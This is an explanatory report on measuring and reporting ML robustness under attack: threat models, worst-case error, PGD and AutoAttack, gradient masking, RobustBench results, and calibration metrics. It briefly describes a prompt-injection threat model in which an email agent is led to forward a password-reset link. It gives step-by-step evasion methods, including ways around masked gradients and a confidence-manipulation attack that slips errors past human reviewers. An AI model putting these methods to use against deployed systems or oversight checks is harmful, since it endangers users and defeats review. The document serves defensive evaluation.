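# Reporting Calibrated Confidence and Worst-Case Performance for Machine Learning Systems Under Attack

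## What a report on performance under attack has to say

A machine learning system is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The simplest kind, a classifier, takes an input such as a photograph and returns a label such as "stop sign", usually with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Language models return text, and agents are language models that can use tools, for example to send messages or run code. Developers mostly describe a classifier by its accuracy, which is the share of test inputs it labels correctly. The test inputs are ordinary examples that the developers kept out of training.

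Some people have reason to make a machine learning system fail, and small changes to its input can be enough. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by an expert committee, describes several cases. AlexNet, an image network from 2012, labels a picture of a school bus as an ostrich after changes to the pixels that people do not notice. Stickers on a stop sign led a model to classify it as a speed limit sign. Altered medical scans that look normal to a radiologist can make a model miss a tumour. The corresponding attack on a language model is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce what its developer has forbidden.

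In a report on performance under attack, a developer or outside tester states how well a system performs against people who attack it. The report needs different figures from an ordinary test report, because an average over ordinary data leaves out most of what an attacker can use.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

The committee studied machine learning in cars, robots, medical devices and power grids, where a failure can injure someone. It did not cover chatbots, and it described the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. It found that two engineering communities have different habits. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports that Thomas Dietterich, a committee member, said at a webinar that machine learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while people who build safety-critical systems worry about worst-case accuracy,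 especially where a mistake means hitting a pedestrian or a worker.

The National Academies committee gives 97.0% as the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, and an error rate of 10⁻⁹, one in a billion, as a common baseline for a safety-critical system. The classifier's 3% error rate is thirty million times that baseline. The comparison is rough because ImageNet errors are counted per image, whereas the aviation requirement that Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) cite in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They add that some medical settings tolerate far more failures. They also cite 90.94% as a record ImageNet accuracy from 2022, so the 97.0%, which comes from a 2019 paper, probably reflects a more lenient way of counting. Even so, the gap is too large for a somewhat better model to close, and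 the committee concludes that engineers have to design the surrounding system to cope with a component that errs.

The distribution of errors matters more here than their number. The National Academies committee explains that statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases to do better on common ones. Suppose that 99% of the inputs in a test set are of a common kind, on which a model is right 99% of the time, and 1% are of a rare kind, on which it is right 20% of the time. Its accuracy is 98.2%, but only while the mix of inputs stays the same. The mix can change in deployment, as in the committee's example of a medical imaging model trained on data from a university hospital and then used on military veterans or rural patients. An attacker can change the mix at will, and one who has found the rare kind will send only inputs of that kind, reducing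 the model's accuracy to 20%.

An attacker often does not need to look for rare inputs, because he can make them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Shifting each one by 3/255 of its range is hard to see, but the shifts add up to as much as moving 1,771 of the numbers from one end of the range to the other. According to the committee, adversarial examples (inputs altered on purpose to make a model err) exist because, with so many dimensions, tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change, which the attacker can aim across the boundary between two labels.

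Safety engineers define risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. Test data can give an estimate of how often fog or worn sensors cause failures, but the frequency of failures caused by an attacker depends on what the attacker decides to do.

### The threat model

No system can withstand an attacker who is allowed to do anything. An attacker who can replace the photograph given to an image classifier, for example, can get any label they want. Every robustness figure therefore depends on a threat model, which states what the attacker can change and by how much, what they know, what their goal is, and what resources they can use. The limit on how much they can change is called the perturbation budget and is usually a distance, written ε or R. The two threat models below are for an image classifier and an agent that reads its user's email.

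| Part | Image classifier | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may change | Any pixel, after the camera has taken the picture | The messages he sends to the user's inbox, but not the user's own instructions |
| By how much | Each colour value by at most 3/255 of its range | Up to five messages of 1,000 words each |
| Knowledge | Everything, including the model's internal parameters | Which product it is, and how it behaves on his own test account |
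| Goal | Any wrong label | The agent forwards a password-reset link to him |
| Cost | Ten hours on one graphics processor | 1,000 practice runs and 500 dollars |

The image budget is the one Corso and colleagues used on wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue slides; the other entries are made up for illustration. Each entry affects the result. A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels greatly, so it falls outside a budget of 3/255 per value, and a model with a perfect score within that budget may still fail on the sticker. Rotating a medical scan also falls outside the budget and can cause a misdiagnosis. If the attacker needs one particular wrong label instead of any wrong label, the attack is harder and the same model scores higher.

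The email attack in the table is a prompt injection, which consists of instructions hidden in content that a model reads and meant to make it act against its user's wishes. The budget constrains this kind of attack much less. A word limit restricts little besides the length of a message, and there is no obvious measure of distance between emails that would define "a small change". This is one reason testers mostly measure the robustness of agents by attacking them. The other is the size of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most agents run. The National Academies committee judged that existing verification methods do not scale far enough to give meaningful safety guarantees for these models.

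### Average, probabilistic and worst-case error

The classifier is $h$, an input is $x$ and its correct label is $y$. The set $\Delta$ contains the changes $\delta$ that the threat model allows, including no change. The expression $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the inputs that the system meets. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) defines the quantities below for general measures of loss. They take this form when we count only right and wrong answers.

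Average error is the chance that the model errs on an ordinary input:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[h(x) \neq y]\,\big]$$

One minus this is clean accuracy. Error under random perturbation is the chance of a mistake when one draws an input and then draws a change at random, from some distribution $r$ over the allowed changes:

$$R_{\text{rand}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{\delta \sim r}[h(x+\delta) \neq y]\,\big]$$

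Worst-case error takes the most damaging allowed change for each input and then averages over inputs:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbb{1}[h(x+\delta) \neq y]\,\Big]$$

An input counts as an error here if any allowed change makes the model get it wrong. True robust accuracy is $1 - R_{\text{adv}}$. The worst case is taken over the changes to each input, but $R_{\text{adv}}$ is still an average over inputs, so it can hide a group of inputs on which the model always fails. For the email agent, where adding $\delta$ makes no sense, one can replace $x+\delta$ with $g(x)$, where $g$ is any allowed operation on the input, such as putting a message into the inbox. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) uses this more general notation.

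Neither $R_{\text{avg}}$ nor $R_{\text{rand}}$ can exceed $R_{\text{adv}}$, since no single change and no average over changes causes more error than the worst change. The gap can be very large. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of inputs under every allowed change, and that for each of the other inputs, 0.1% of the allowed changes cause an error. Its error under random perturbation is then about 5.1%, while its worst-case error is 100%.

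Whether a report should give performance under random changes or under the worst-case change depends on what causes the changes. Random perturbation is a fair model of a noisy sensor. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) uses it to measure performance under a natural kind of noise. The paper calls this quantity "average-case robustness", which is easy to confuse with plain average accuracy. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* calls the corresponding attacker "lazy" because he samples a change, while the standard attacker searches through all of them.

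There is a serious case for something in between. Training against worst-case changes costs clean accuracy, and there is evidence that adversarial examples sit in regions of very small volume, so Robey and colleagues argue that such training overcompensates for rare events. They propose to count an input as an error only if more than a share $\rho$ of the allowed changes break it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\mathbb{1}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{\delta \sim r}[h(x+\delta) \neq y] > \rho\,\big]\,\big]$$

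With $\rho$ at 1%, the training method beat every alternative tested by six percentage points on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images. The method may well be a sensible way to train a model, but this result is not a sensible headline figure for performance under attack. If 1% of the changes break an input, an attacker guessing at random will find one in about 100 tries, and real attackers search more efficiently than that.

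### What one test set can show

Nobody can check every change in the budget one by one, and for a deep network the search for the worst change is a hard optimization problem with no assurance of finding the answer. Testers approach true robust accuracy from two sides. They can run attacks and count the inputs that the model still gets right, which gives empirical robust accuracy. Or they can try to construct a certificate for each input, a proof that no change within the budget makes the model err, and count the proofs, which gives certified accuracy. For the same model, inputs and threat model,

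$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{empirical robust accuracy}$$

The left side holds because every input with a valid proof is robust, while some robust inputs may lack a proof. The right side holds because every robust input survives whatever attack one runs, while some survivors would fall to a better one. (Some certificates carry a small stated chance of error, and then the left side carries it too.)

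Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 test images right when they are clean. It still gets 710 right under the strongest attack that the testers tried, and the testers can prove 600 safe.

| What happened to the image | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong without any attack | 50 |
| Right when clean, wrong under attack | 240 |
| Survived the attack, no proof | 110 |
| Proved right for every change in the budget | 600 |

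True robust accuracy on this set lies between 60% and 71%. The uncertainty comes entirely from the 110 images that nobody has broken or proved safe. Further work can only narrow the range, since stronger attacks can lower the 71% and better proof methods can raise the 60%. A report that gives only the 71% presents the most favourable value the evidence allows. That figure is in line with results on RobustBench, a public benchmark for robustness to attack, where the National Academies committee found that the field had not got much above 70%. Applying the result to similar images outside this set of 1,000 adds a sampling error of about three percentage points on either side.

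Not every input comes from an attacker, of course. If a share $\alpha$ of them does, if he picks his inputs at random from the same mix as everybody else, and if he always finds the worst change, the expected error is

$$R_{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{avg}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{adv}}$$

In the example, $R_{\text{avg}}$ is 5% and $R_{\text{adv}}$ is between 29% and 40%. If one input in ten is attacked, chosen at random, the expected error is between 7.4% and 8.5%. But an attacker who knows which inputs are fragile will attack only images that the model would otherwise get right and that he can break. The error is then $R_{\text{avg}} + \min(\alpha,\, R_{\text{adv}} - R_{\text{avg}})$, which is 15%.

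Blended figures like these help someone budget for losses from many small frauds, but they are nearly useless when an attacker needs only one success. With one input in a hundred under attack, the random-choice formula gives at most 5.35%, hardly more than the clean error. Yet the attack worked on 240 of the 950 images the model had classified correctly, about one in four, so an attacker who tries ten such images has roughly a 95% chance of breaking at least one. Also, nobody knows $\alpha$ in advance, and it will rise if attacks are profitable. It is better to report $R_{\text{avg}}$ and the bounds on $R_{\text{adv}}$ separately and let readers put in their own $\alpha$.

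### Confidence, attack results and known failures

Error rates under attack are one of three things a report should include. Another is evidence of the system's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Safety engineers need this evidence because they build fallbacks that rely on the stated confidence. For example, a car can slow down and take more pictures when its vision component reports high uncertainty. An attack that produces a wrong label with high confidence also keeps the fallback from triggering.

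The report should also list known failures, with the trigger and effect of each, because engineers can act on these details and accuracy figures don't include them. In 2018, an autonomous Uber car that was not under attack killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Academies committee recounts that the perception system switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", and the car braked late.

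A single robustness score cannot replace these three, because a system can be good at one and bad at another, and an average doesn't show which. Corso and colleagues provide evidence for this. They scored over 500 models on three real-world image tasks, measuring five properties of reliability: accuracy on ordinary data, robustness when conditions shift, robustness to attack, calibration, and the ability to flag inputs from outside the system's domain. After they controlled for differences between families of training methods, most pairs of properties were nearly unrelated, with one explaining less than 20% of the variation in the other. They still average the five into one reliability score, but concede that this loses detail and that the weights should depend on the application.

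Averaging the five scores can hide a complete failure under attack. A model that scores 0.9 on four properties and zero on robustness to attack gets 0.72 overall, the same as a model that scores 0.72 on all five. In their experiments, temperature scaling, a simple correction to a model's stated confidence, raised the overall score with no strong effect on robustness to attack. The attack score can also mislead, because they define it as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. A model with 50% clean accuracy and 40% accuracy under attack scores 0.80, while the model in the example above, with 95% and 71%, scores 0.75.

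## Measuring robustness by attacking the model

Testers measure empirical robust accuracy by searching for a change to each image, within the budget, that makes the classifier err. The search can fail because no such change exists or because the tester searched badly, and the final percentage looks the same in both cases.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the strongest attack of its kind, and many later attacks build on it. It assumes a white-box attacker, meaning one who knows the model's parameters. He also needs a loss, which is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The common choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The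 gradient of the loss lists, for every number in the image, how fast the loss changes as that number goes up. An attack on one image runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every number in the image by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the budget, by moving any number that has gone too far to the nearest allowed value.
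5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then restart from a new random point.

Write $x^t$ for the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ for the step size, $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\Pi$ for the projection. One step is then

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Most work on images uses an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which lets each colour value change by at most ε. The table shows how one step of size 2 changes three colour values, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8.

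| | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 120 | 200 | 3 |
| Random start | 127 | 195 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0.4 | −0.02 | −1.1 |
| After the step | 129 | 193 | −1 |
| After projection | 128 | 193 | 0 |

The step uses only the sign of the gradient, so the second value moves by 2 even though it hardly affects the loss. Because each value has its own limit, moving all of them by the full step raises the loss fastest, at least while the loss is close to linear. The projection pulls the first value back to 128, 8 above the original. It pulls the third to 0 because colour values cannot be negative.

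An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε from the original image. It needs little computation but misses many adversarial examples, because the loss is not linear over that distance. An attacker can also run PGD with a different loss to find other failures, such as a wrong label with high confidence.

Each run of PGD ends near a local maximum, a point from which no small step raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist. Restarts still matter for single images. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) used 100 restarts and counted the most successful one for each image.

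Results from different attacks should be combined in the same way, image by image. If two attacks each break 20 out of 100 images, and 10 of those images are broken by both, either attack alone gives a score of 80%, but only 70 images survive both. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports this combined figure as "ensemble accuracy", next to the scores for single attacks.

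### Adversarial training

PGD is also the basis of the main defence. In adversarial training, developers attack each batch of training images and then train the model to label the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimum over the model's parameters of a maximum over the attacker's changes:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

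Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum in adversarial training, which is the highest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause. This takes a lot of computation, since ten steps of PGD add ten gradient computations to every training update. A model trained this way on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, kept 46% accuracy under the strongest white-box attacks tested.

Training against a weak attack can produce a model that resists only that attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) includes a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples at 8/255 that classified 84.89% of clean images correctly but 0.00% under AutoAttack, a suite of stronger attacks. Someone who tested it only with FGSM could have reported excellent robustness. The overestimate is smaller with a better attack but still large. Another network in the same study scored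 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

### Gradient masking and the two audits

Some defences stop PGD without making the model more robust, because they deprive the attacker of a useful gradient. Researchers call this gradient masking. For example, a defence might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the classifier. Values of 114 and 115 both become 112, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it started. But if the attacker changes a value from 119 to 121, the rounded value changes from 112 to 128. The defence has turned a change of 2 into a change of 16, so it may even have helped the attacker.

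Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described ways around masking. If a defence includes a step such as rounding, the attacker runs the defence as usual but computes the gradient as if that step returned its input unchanged. The gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough over many updates. If a defence transforms the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If a defence passes the image through a long loop, in which gradients shrink to nothing or explode, the attacker can restrict the search to images that the loop leaves unchanged and skip the loop when computing the gradient.

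They then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The developers of all nine had claimed robustness to white-box attack without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Within the budgets the developers had chosen, the new attacks broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and broke the seventh partly, reducing it to 55%. (Some of these figures leave out adversarial training that the developers had suggested adding.) The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry's model kept 47% accuracy, about what its developers had reported.

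Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of masking that a tester can check for:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with access.
- The attack does not reach 100% success when the budget is unlimited.
- Trying 100,000 random changes finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

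These checks take little effort, but they do not catch every case. It is also not enough for a defence's own developers to try an adaptive attack, which is one designed against that particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the published defences they examined, although the developers had already tried such attacks. They chose these defences for teaching purposes, so the result does not show how many defences in general would fail. It does suggest that people are poor at breaking what they have just built and hope to publish. Researchers repeated the exercise on defences for language models in 2025, with much the same outcome.

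### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A bad choice of step size or loss can make an attack fail, and the resulting score will be too high. Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack to take these choices away from the tester, who supplies only a model, a set of images and a budget. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size when progress stalls.
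- Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed at particular wrong labels in turn.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label.
- Square Attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

The second loss deals with models that are extremely sure of themselves. Let $z$ be the scores that the model computes for each label before converting them to probabilities, with $z_{\pi_1}$ the largest and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third largest. In its simplest form, without a target label, the loss is

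$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Scores of 9, 5 and 4, with the first label correct, give a ratio of −0.8. If a developer multiplies all scores by 100, the predicted labels stay the same, but the computer rounds the probability of the correct label to 1. Cross-entropy and its gradient then vanish and ordinary PGD stops working, while the ratio is still −0.8.

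An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all models without special training to below 10%.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In a copy from about late 2020, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model fell from 94.78% accuracy on clean images to 0.00% under attack. Four defences proposed in 2019 and 2020 scored below 2% under attack, though all had clean accuracy near 90%. The Mądry model scored 44.04%, so three sets of testers had by then put its accuracy under attack between 44% and 47%. Such agreement over several years of attacks is better evidence of robustness than any single score.

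RobustBench excludes models that have zero gradients, use randomness or contain an optimization loop, because these features often make gradient attacks harder without making the model more robust. The exclusions closely match the kinds of masking that Athalye and colleagues found. The maintainers argue that accurate robustness estimates for the remaining models mostly don't require adaptive attacks, which are slow and by definition not standardized. They still invite adaptive attacks and publish the lowest accuracy anyone has shown for each model.

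*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the leaderboard in July 2026. The table lists the most robust model on each of three test sets and, for comparison, the best clean accuracy of any ordinary model.

| Test set | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy, same model | Clean accuracy, best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
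| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, AutoAttack still makes the best model misclassify about one in five of the images it otherwise gets right. On ImageNet, the attacker can change each colour value by only half as much as on CIFAR-10. Progress was quick at first, with the best CIFAR-10 score already at 65.87% in late 2020, but the newest model Bunzel found on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

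The last column overstates how much clean accuracy a model loses by being made robust, because the best ordinary models also have better architectures and in some cases more data. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones with the same or a similar architecture, the average loss of clean accuracy was 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet. For many of the CIFAR-10 models he had to use a related architecture, since nobody had published a figure for the exact one. A developer who reports a robust model's clean accuracy should also report the ordinary model's, so that readers can see how much was lost.

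### Where the standard suite still misleads

All three leading models use MeanSparse, a modification that itself masks gradients. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) takes an adversarially trained model and replaces any internal value close to its average over the training data with that average. Small changes around the average then have no effect, which blocks some of the attacker's influence but also makes the gradient zero at those points. The modification raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28% and the ImageNet record from 59.56% to 62.12%.

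Amini and colleagues acknowledged the masking and used a small network, a ResNet-18, to test whether it explains the gain. At a moderate setting, MeanSparse raised the network's accuracy under Square Attack, which needs no gradient, from 57.37% to 60.30%. The gradient attacks also remained stronger than Square Attack, so one symptom of masking was absent. They then wrote an adaptive attack that steers away from changes MeanSparse would block. MeanSparse had raised accuracy under PGD from 51.56% to 53.89%, and accuracy under the adaptive attack was 53.56%, so most of the gain remained.

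This is decent evidence, but it comes from a network far smaller than the record holders. The adaptive attack also still used the masked gradient, whereas the method from the 2018 audit would have computed the gradient as if MeanSparse weren't there. The records may hold up, but until somebody runs an attack with that method on the large models, it seems sensible to treat the last 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on ImageNet as provisional.

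A score also applies only to the threat model's norm, which is its measure of the size of a change. The other common norm besides $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With colours scaled from 0 to 1, an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker shift all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 2.3/255 each, or shift a single number by half its range. The single large shift is far outside an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, so training for that budget never exposes the model to it.

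Amini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 only against $\ell_\infty$ changes and, before adding MeanSparse, also tested it with $\ell_2$ attacks. It scored 49.12% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 8/255 and 59.98% under $\ell_2$ attacks at 0.5. The second figure is higher because the $\ell_2$ budget is easier to resist. A fairer comparison is the ResNet-18 in RobustBench's $\ell_2$ list of late 2020, which scored 67.68%, so the mismatch between training and attack probably lowered accuracy by about eight points. *Auto-ART* (2026) applied attacks in several norms to ten models from the $\ell_\infty$ leaderboard and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points.

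Readers cannot extrapolate to larger budgets within the same norm either. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), small CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD scored 46.95% under AutoAttack at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255 and 22.29% at 16/255. Networks trained with FreeAT, which requires less compute, scored 40.23% at 8/255 and 28.04% at 12/255, but 0.00% at 16/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests at four budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, which at least shows how fast the score falls.

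AutoAttack is least informative about physical changes. A sticker on a stop sign falls outside the usual perturbation budgets, and it also has to fool the model from different distances and in different light. To measure robustness to stickers, testers have to photograph them, or simulate them from many viewpoints, and report the result under a separate threat model.

Cameras also shake and fail when nobody is attacking. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a procedure for such cases, which comes from Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI for industry. Engineers first set the largest drop in performance they will tolerate at a given strength of disturbance. They then apply the disturbance to the test data and compare the result with normal performance. If the drop is slightly too large, they can weaken the disturbance until the model passes.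 If it is much too large, they stop. The programme's tools imitate camera vibration with blur and sensor failure with missing pixels or lines, and one of them runs PGD and other adversarial attacks.

The procedure gives engineers the strongest disturbance at which the system still meets its target. A report should also state the original requirement. A model that had to tolerate a blur of 3 pixels but passes only at 2 has failed, and calling it "robust to a blur of 2 pixels" hides the failure. A good result on random disturbances is also little evidence of how the system would perform against an attacker. Awadid and Robert report that industrial partners used the procedure on weld inspection and demand forecasting, but the results are confidential.

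### What has to accompany the number

A reader needs to know the test conditions to tell whether the model is robust or the attack was weak. The invented entries below show the conditions that could be reported with the earlier example, in which 710 of 1,000 images survived.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | $\ell_\infty$, at most 8/255 per colour value; any wrong label; attacker knows the parameters and the defence |
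| Attacks and versions | AutoAttack, standard version, with the release number of the code; PGD |
| Steps and restarts | AutoAttack's fixed settings; PGD with 200 steps of 1/255 and 20 restarts |
| Inputs | 1,000 test images, drawn at random before any attack; 950 right when clean |
| Adaptive attempts | Two; the first broke 14 images that AutoAttack had not, the second broke no others |
| Compute | 9 hours on one graphics processor, and three working days to write the adaptive attacks |
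| Result | 710 images survived every attack |

Such a table should include even small departures from the standard settings. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left FAB out of AutoAttack and used a quarter of the CIFAR test images, and its scores were about 0.5% higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. The paper discloses these changes and applies them to all the models it compares, so its own comparisons are fair, but comparing its scores with RobustBench's would show a false improvement.

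Testers have a reason to cut compute, because attacks can take hours. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) needed 5.4 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, to run AutoAttack on 1,000 images against one large ImageNet model. They propose a much faster measure that checks whether a model's gradient follows the visible structure of the image. It ranked 14 models in 18 seconds. Across their tests, it agreed with the attack-based ranking on about 84% of pairs of models. The measure could help a developer choose which models to attack properly, but it doesn't give an accuracy figure. Because Wang and colleagues judged it by its agreement with PGD and AutoAttack, there is also no evidence that it would detect weaknesses that both attacks miss.

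Failed adaptive attacks need the most explanation, because the failure may come from a bug in the attack's code. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can break published defences, reports a useful baseline of 85.8% average accuracy under an "attack" that returns every image unchanged. A tester can rule out the worst mistakes by showing that the attack breaks the same model with the defence switched off and reaches 100% success with an unlimited budget.

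Publishing the outcome for each image also helps. The next tester can then run a new attack on only the 710 surviving images and subtract those on which the attack succeeds. This saves at least a quarter of the work.

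## Calibrated confidence and how attacks distort it

Accuracy under attack depends only on the labels a model gives. Many systems also act on each label's confidence score, which an attacker can change without changing the label. Such an attack affects neither clean accuracy nor accuracy under attack, but it makes the system far more dangerous to rely on.

### Measuring calibration

If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise for every other value:

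$$\mathbb{P}(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Testers usually summarize the departure from this ideal as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct labels. They then average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. For bin $m$, write $w_m$ for its share of all predictions, $a_m$ for the share of its labels that are correct, and $q_m$ for its average confidence. The formula, which Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks*, give in a longer notation, is

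$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,|a_m - q_m|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. Write $p_n$ for the confidence of prediction $n$ out of $N$, and let $c_n$ be 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is not. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(p_n - c_n)^2$$

This version scores only the label the model predicted. Another version sums the squared errors for all possible labels and gives larger values, so a report should state which one it uses.

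Here are twenty invented predictions, 14 of them correct.

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 15 points |
| 65% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 15 points |
| 55% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 15 points |

With one bin per row, the ECE is 15%. If the tester combines the lower two rows into one bin, that bin has an average confidence of 60% and 6 of its 10 labels are correct, so it has no gap and the ECE falls to 7.5%. The model hasn't changed, but its underconfidence at 65% now cancels its overconfidence at 55%.

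Very narrow bins cause a different problem because each holds few predictions. If a bin holds 100 predictions and the model is right 80% of the time, chance alone typically moves the observed accuracy four points up or down. The ECE counts a gap in either direction as error, so even a perfectly calibrated model scores above zero on a finite test set. Testers can also choose bins of equal width or bins with equal numbers of predictions. Two ECE figures are comparable only if they use similar binning and test set sizes.

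A low ECE also doesn't make the confidence useful. Suppose another model gives the same twenty labels but states 70% confidence every time. Its ECE is 0, yet its scores give no hint which six labels are wrong. The Brier score does pick this up. It is 0.2025 for the model in the table and 0.21 for the constant one. To see why, group the predictions by confidence, and let $w_g$ be the share of predictions in group $g$, $p_g$ their confidence and $a_g$ the share that is correct. Then

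$$\text{Brier} = \sum_g w_g\,(p_g - a_g)^2 + \sum_g w_g\,a_g(1-a_g)$$

The left sum penalizes miscalibration, and the right sum penalizes failing to separate labels that are probably right from those that are probably wrong. The model in the table scores 0.0225 + 0.18, and the constant model scores 0 + 0.21.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Forecasters can't improve it by reporting the same confidence every time, as they can with the ECE. But the Brier score alone doesn't show whether a poor result comes from calibration or separation, so a report needs both the Brier score and the ECE. It should also include a reliability diagram, which plots the share correct against the average confidence for each bin. In a diagram of the table, the points for 95% and 55% would lie below the diagonal and the point for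 65% above it, a difference in direction that the ECE doesn't show.

### What people use confidence for

People mostly use confidence to decide which predictions to trust. In selective prediction, a system acts on a label if its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other cases to a person. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system acts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) gives the example of a small network that misclassifies about 5% of all CIFAR-10 test images but only 0.5% of the 80% with the highest confidence. A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the average of those risks. The curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it can be good even when calibration is poor.

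Suppose the twenty predictions above feed a system with a confidence threshold of 90%. An attacker raises the confidence of all six wrong labels to 95%, leaves four correct labels at 95%, and lowers the other ten correct labels to 65% or 55%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 20 | 70% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| ECE, three bins | 15% | 47.5% |
| Brier score | 0.2025 | 0.3525 |
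| Cases passed to a person | 10 | 10 |
| Error rate among the cases acted on | 20% | 60% |

An operator who monitors accuracy, average confidence or the full histogram of scores will notice nothing. The reviewer checks ten correct labels, and all six errors go through unchecked.

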